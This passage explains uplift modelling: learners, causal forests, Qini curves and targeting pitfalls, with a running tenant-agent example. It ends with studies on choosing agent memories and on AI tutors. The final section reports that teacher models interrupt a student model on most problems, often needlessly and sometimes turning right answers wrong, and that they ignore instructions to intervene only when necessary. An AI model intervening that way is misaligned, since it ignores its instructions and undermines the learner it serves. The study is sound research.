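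US Bank ran into this problem when it mailed its existing customers to promote a product. Mailing everyone was profitable. Mailing the 30% that a response model ranked highest produced almost no extra sales, because those customers would have bought anyway. An uplift model picked a different 30%, who accounted for 90% of the extra sales that came from mailing everyone.

Some campaigns did harm. One mobile phone company's effort to keep its customers raised the share who left from 9% to 10%. When it contacted only the 30% of customers that an uplift model selected, the share who left fell below 8%. These success stories come from people who developed and sold the software. The Research Excellence Framework's *Uplift modelling for improved customer targeting* notes that Quadstone, the company behind the software, long kept the details of the algorithms confidential.

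Eva Ascarza's *Retention Futility* (2018) provides more independent evidence. Companies trying to keep customers had usually targeted those most likely to leave. Ascarza ran field experiments with a North American membership organisation, which added a gift to its renewal letters, and a Middle Eastern phone company, which offered extra credit. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award* (2023), targeting customers by their sensitivity to the offer, not their risk of leaving, cut departures by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers at highest risk made more of them leave.

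Stochastic Solutions, Radcliffe's consultancy, suggests that a customer at high risk of leaving is often dissatisfied but stays out of lethargy, so a phone call may prompt them to leave. Even useful advice can drive customers away. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* describes a field experiment in which a phone company recommended cheaper plans to some of its customers. Within three months, 10% of those customers had left, compared with 6% of the control group.

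### When the people most at risk gain least

Targeting by risk can fail even when the action harms no one. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) studied trials in which New York community colleges sent students texts and emails about renewing their financial aid applications. In 2017, the reminders raised the share of students who applied by the deadline by 6.4 percentage points, from a base of 37%, and the researchers found no sign that the reminders discouraged anyone from applying.

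If the colleges could have reminded only half the students, choosing them at random would have produced half of the total gain. Choosing students by estimated uplift would have produced about 68% of it, and the researchers' preferred method about 75%. Choosing the students least likely to apply did very poorly. Students with a middling chance of applying were the best choice, and even picking those most likely to apply worked well.

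In a simple model that fits these results, a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same factor. If that factor is 1.5, a student with a 5% chance of applying rises to 7.3%, one with a 50% chance rises to 60%, and one with a 95% chance rises to 96.6%. The student in the middle gains most because a small push is more likely to change whether they apply.

Mailing the likeliest buyers wasted postage at US Bank, but choosing the likeliest applicants was reasonable in New York. No rule of thumb seems to cover both cases, so the tenant agent would need its own trial data.

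### How to estimate uplift

The usual methods use data from a randomised trial, or records that include every important confounder and satisfy positivity. Most work with any prediction algorithm. In what follows, the tenant agent has helped a random 80% of tenants and knows every tenant's circumstances.

The S-learner ("single") trains one model μ̂ to predict recovery from a tenant's circumstances and whether the agent helped. It then runs the model twice for each tenant, with help switched on and off, and subtracts:

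τ̂(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0).

The S-learner's weakness is that it treats help as just one input among many. Income predicts recovery far better than the agent's help does, so the model can overlook the help, a risk that *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) warns about. It would then predict that help makes no difference to anyone. The S-learner does better when the effect follows a simple pattern, according to *Estimating Individual Treatment Effects using Non-Parametric Regression Models* (2020).

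The T-learner ("two") trains one model on the tenants who got help and another on those who didn't, then subtracts their predictions:

τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x).

Fitting separate models to the treated and untreated groups ensures that the treatment isn't overlooked, but in Radcliffe and Surry's experience this fails rather badly in all but the simplest cases. Neither model is fitted to the difference between the groups, which can be small. A typical mailing might raise purchases only from 1% to 1.1%. The models therefore mostly predict who buys, and may discard the facts that predict who is persuadable. To illustrate this, Radcliffe and Surry generated 64,000 artificial records with two characteristics, x and y. The outcome depended mostly on x, but the uplift depended only on y. They trained a decision tree on each group, and both trees had the same structure because x dominated the outcome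 in both groups, even though x was useless for deciding whom to treat.

Künzel and colleagues designed the X-learner for trials in which one group is much larger than the other. It begins with the T-learner's two models and uses each group's model to fill in the other group's missing outcomes. Suppose a tenant between jobs got help and recovered. The model of unhelped tenants gives that tenant a 50% chance of recovering without help, so the imputed effect is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. For a similar tenant who got no help and didn't recover, the model of helped tenants gives a 67.5% chance with help, so the imputed effect is 0.675 − 0 = +0.675. A single imputed effect means little, but the average over all tenants between jobs is 0.175 if both models are right.

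The X-learner then trains a model on the imputed effects in each group and combines the two:

τ̂(x) = g(x) τ̂₀(x) + [1 − g(x)] τ̂₁(x),

where τ̂₀ comes from the unhelped tenants and τ̂₁ from the helped ones. A good choice for the weight g(x) is the probability of getting help, here 0.8. Most of the weight then goes to τ̂₀, whose imputed effects rely on the model with more data behind it.

The R-learner ("residual") first predicts two things without regard to what the agent did: the tenant's chance of recovery m(x), averaged over helped and unhelped tenants, and the chance of getting help e(x). It then looks for the function τ that best explains the surprises, by minimising

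Σ { [Yᵢ − m(xᵢ)] − [Aᵢ − e(xᵢ)] τ(xᵢ) }²,

where Aᵢ is 1 if the agent helped tenant i and 0 if not. For tenants between jobs, m is 0.8 × 67.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 64%. Those with help recover 3.5 points more often than that, and their "surprise" in treatment is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which gives 3.5/0.2 = 17.5 points. Those without help recover 14 points less often, with a surprise of −0.8, and −14/−0.8 is also 17.5.

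A causal forest looks for differences in uplift directly. Athey and colleagues drew 3,000 random samples of their students and grew a tree on each, repeatedly splitting the students so that the estimated effect differed as much as possible between branches. To estimate a new student's uplift, the forest takes the students who most often end up in the same branch as that student and compares those who got reminders with those who didn't. Each tree uses some of its students to choose the splits and the others to measure the effect, because a split that looks good by luck would otherwise produce an exaggerated effect.

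In simulations by Künzel and colleagues, the X-learner did well overall, but no method was best in every case. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* describes the X- and R-learners as strong choices, based on earlier simulations. Researchers can't rank the methods in the same way on real data because they don't know the true effects.

### Uplift curves and the Qini coefficient

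Although nobody can check one tenant's predicted uplift, trial data can show whether a model ranks tenants well. The standard tool is an uplift curve, also called a Qini curve, and it takes four steps:

1. Take trial participants whose records played no part in building the model.
2. Sort them from the highest predicted uplift to the lowest.
3. For the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, subtract the recovery rate of the unhelped from that of the helped.
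4. Multiply each difference by the number of people in that slice, and plot the result against the share of people in it.

In a trial of 1,000 tenants split evenly, a perfect ranking would put the 400 tenants between jobs first. Of the 200 with help, 135 recover (67.5%), and of the 200 without help, 100 do (50%). Helping all 400 would therefore produce 17.5% × 400 = 70 extra recoveries. The table shows the extra recoveries per 1,000 tenants under four ways of choosing:

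| Share of tenants helped | Highest uplift first | Most likely to recover with help first | Most at risk first | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35 | 0 | −20 | 10 |
| 40% | 70 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| 60% | 70 | 35 | 50 | 30 |
| 80% | 70 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The Qini coefficient is the area between a model's curve and the straight line for random choice. Here it is 29 for the ranking by uplift, 1 for the ranking by likely success and −1 for the ranking by risk. The curve for the uplift ranking falls at the end because the agent harms the last 200 tenants.

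Off-policy evaluation can also turn the trial's records into a success rate for any rule for choosing. Because everyone had the same chance of getting help, it reduces here to a formula from Fernández-Loría and Provost's *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021):

share chosen × success rate of chosen people who got help + share not chosen × success rate of other people who got none.

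For the rule "help only tenants between jobs", this is 0.4 × 67.5% + 0.6 × 75% = 72%.

Which of two models is better can depend on how many customers are contacted, and a single coefficient can hide this. In an example from Radcliffe and Surry, one model is better for reaching a small share of customers and another for a large share. If contacting each 1% of customers costs $1,000 and each extra sale earns $150, the first model's best campaign reaches 40% of customers and makes $62,000, while the second model's best reaches 60% and makes $70,500.

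### Whether good targeting needs accurate estimates

Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that an agent can choose whom to help without estimating uplift accurately. It needs to know only whether the uplift is above some threshold, such as zero or the cost of helping. If a model puts the uplift for tenants between jobs at 40 points and the harm to those with informal deals at 1 point, both estimates are badly wrong but still lead to the right decisions. With a threshold of zero, an estimate of −1 for a group whose true uplift is +1 is much more accurate but leads to the wrong decision.

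They draw the more surprising conclusion that confounded data can be good enough, or even better than trial data. Consider a group with a true uplift of 5 points and a threshold of zero:

| Data | Average estimate | Standard error | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 5 | 5 | 16% |
| Many records, slight confounding | 3 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Many records, strong confounding | −1 | 1 | 84% |

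The trial is right on average but noisy, so a large set of slightly biased records leads to better decisions. If the confounding is strong, however, more records only make the wrong decision more certain, and the records alone don't show how strong it is. Bias that exaggerates the benefit would do no damage in this group, but it could make the letter appear to help tenants it harms.

A company may not even need to estimate effects to choose whom to target. Fernández-Loría and Provost used data on almost 14 million people from Criteo, an advertising company that had chosen at random who saw an ad. One decision tree estimated the ad's effect. Another predicted who would buy without seeing the ad, using data from only the 15% of people who hadn't seen it. At any given cost, choosing people with the second tree produced at least as many extra purchases as choosing them with the first.

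*The Amenability Framework* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2025) explains when to expect this. An ad may sway only 200 or 300 people in 100,000, so estimates of who they are are mostly noise. Interest in the product is easier to predict, and interested people are also easier to persuade. Even the most interested people are unlikely to buy without the ad. Tenants are different because most of them recover without help, and those most likely to recover have nothing to gain from it.

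*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) defends estimating effects because it forces researchers to state their assumptions and lets them rule out useless options with confidence. This position is close to that of Fernández-Loría and Provost, who relied on a randomised trial to show that their simpler tree worked and point out that checking a rule usually takes far less data than training an accurate uplift model. The tenant agent could reasonably choose tenants by any method, as long as it uses a random holdout group to check whether the choice was good.

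### How targeting goes wrong

The most common problem is small groups. In the trial of 1,000 tenants, only 200 have an informal deal with their landlord, of whom 100 received help and 100 did not. The estimated effect on them would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the trial would often miss a harm of 10 points. Detecting it reliably would take about 370 such tenants in each arm, or a trial of about 3,700 tenants overall.

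Uplift estimates become less reliable when an agent searches through many groups for the largest one. If the true effect were 5 points for everyone and the agent split its 1,000 tenants into 20 groups of 50, the best-looking group would show an uplift of about 30 points on average, just by chance. Even with more than 25,000 students in one year's trial and 40,000 in the other's, Athey and colleagues found that real differences in uplift were only 55% to 79% as large as their forest had estimated. *Significance-First Splitting* (Hadjipantelis, Chiang and Nagesh, 2026) makes the related criticism that Radcliffe and Surry's trees find promising subgroups without valid measures of uncertainty.

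The people a model selects also depend on the outcome it learns from. If the tenant agent counts arrears cleared within a month, it may favour tenants who will take out an expensive loan to clear them. A better measure can take years to observe, and the agent has to choose whom to help before then. Fernández-Loría and Loría argue that ranking people by the effect on a short-term outcome sometimes works better than ranking them by noisy estimates of the long-term effect. This requires that the people who gain most in the short term also gain most later, which isn't true of the tenants who take out loans.

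Finally, ranking by uplift can leave out the people in most need. Tenants with an informal deal have the lowest recovery rate of the three groups, and the agent would give them nothing. It is right to withhold a letter that would harm them, but they still need other help. The choice is harder when the people in most need would gain a little. If help raises recovery from 20% to 30% in a poorer group, 100 places would produce 10 extra recoveries there, compared with 17.5 among tenants between jobs. Someone who values a recovery in the poorer group more than 1.75 times as highly should still help that group first, but no trial can determine how much more a recovery there should count. The New York colleges faced a similar choice, since reminders had less effect on students who had dropped out partway through the year.

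### Choosing memories by the difference they make

*UpliftMem* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) runs the same software tasks with and without stored memories to learn which memories an agent should read. In their example, an agent has to buy a waterproof backpack for under $60. It picks one for $49 when it has no memories, but buys one for $89 when given a relevant-looking memory that recommends it.

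The researchers define the uplift of a set of memories S on a task c as

Δ(c, S) = V(c, S) − V(c, no memories),

where V is the expected score of the same agent, with a bonus for finishing cheaply. They train a small model to predict Δ. For each new task, it starts with no memories and considers adding similar ones, and it can also decide that the agent should read none. It scores whole sets because two memories may repeat or contradict each other.

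This runs into the hot stove effect, because the agent seldom uses a set that the model underrates. UpliftMem therefore pays for extra training runs with neglected sets, but only where a result could change the choice. If μ is the predicted gap between two sets and s is how much uncertainty about that gap the run would remove, measured as a standard deviation, the run is worth

s × [φ(t) − t Φ(−t)], with t = |μ|/s,

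where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. With s = 0.1, a run is worth 0.040 if the two sets are tied, but only 0.0008 if the predicted gap is 0.2.

The table shows success rates for two small models with no memory, with ReasoningBank's self-graded memory and with UpliftMem:

| Task and model | No memory | ReasoningBank | UpliftMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| New household tasks, Qwen3-4B | 50.0% | 66.4% | 70.9% |
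| New household tasks, Qwen3-8B | 76.9% | 74.6% | 79.1% |
| Online shopping, Qwen3-4B | 38.0% | 32.4% | 45.6% |
| Online shopping, Qwen3-8B | 41.6% | 31.0% | 44.0% |
| Coding, Qwen3-4B | 31.9% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| Coding, Qwen3-8B | 40.4% | 37.7% | 42.7% |

ReasoningBank did worse than no memory in five of the six rows, which a developer would have missed by looking only at success rates with memory. UpliftMem always did better than no memory, but by less than three points for the larger model. On the coding tasks, that model scored 42.7% both with UpliftMem and with memories chosen at random. Liang and colleagues also tested how well the predictions transferred by leaving one of five types of memory problem out of the training. When the agent could read at most three memories, accuracy on the omitted type fell by 2 to 34 points, depending on the type.

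### Help that nobody needed

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain et al., 2026) applies the same comparison to tutoring. A small "student" model attempted 1,500 problems in mathematics, debugging and brain teasers, and got 43% of them right. A larger "teacher" model then read the student's reasoning a few words at a time and could interrupt once with a message, after which the student continued from that point.

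The four teachers stepped in on 90% of problems, after seeing an average of only 18% of the reasoning. Their messages turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. In the other 69%, whether the answer was correct did not change. GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the solutions that would have been correct anyway. Telling teachers to step in only if truly necessary made little difference. The student's answers vary somewhat from run to run, so the messages probably did not cause a few of the changes in each direction.

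In another version, the teachers saw the student's whole unaided attempt and whether it was right, so they effectively saw Y(0). They stepped in on 54% of problems, and almost never when the student had been right. The net gain per message rose from 20 to 30 percentage points, and only 1.2% of messages did harm. Much of the unneeded help therefore came from not knowing how the student would have done alone.

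The messages did little to help the student with later problems. When it tackled a new problem that needed the same skill, with the earlier episode in its prompt, its accuracy changed by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in debugging and +4 in brain teasers. None of these changes was clearly different from zero. A model reading a transcript is a weak substitute for a person learning over weeks, so these results are weak evidence about human students.

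Fifty people also played the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers. Those who read the reasoning step by step intervened on 74% of problems, compared with 94% for the models. They waited until they had seen 74% of the reasoning, compared with 24% for the models, and were less likely to give away the full solution. Waiting gave them more evidence about whether the student needed help. Similarly, the tenant agent could wait a week after a missed payment unless the case is urgent, since some tenants will catch up in that time.
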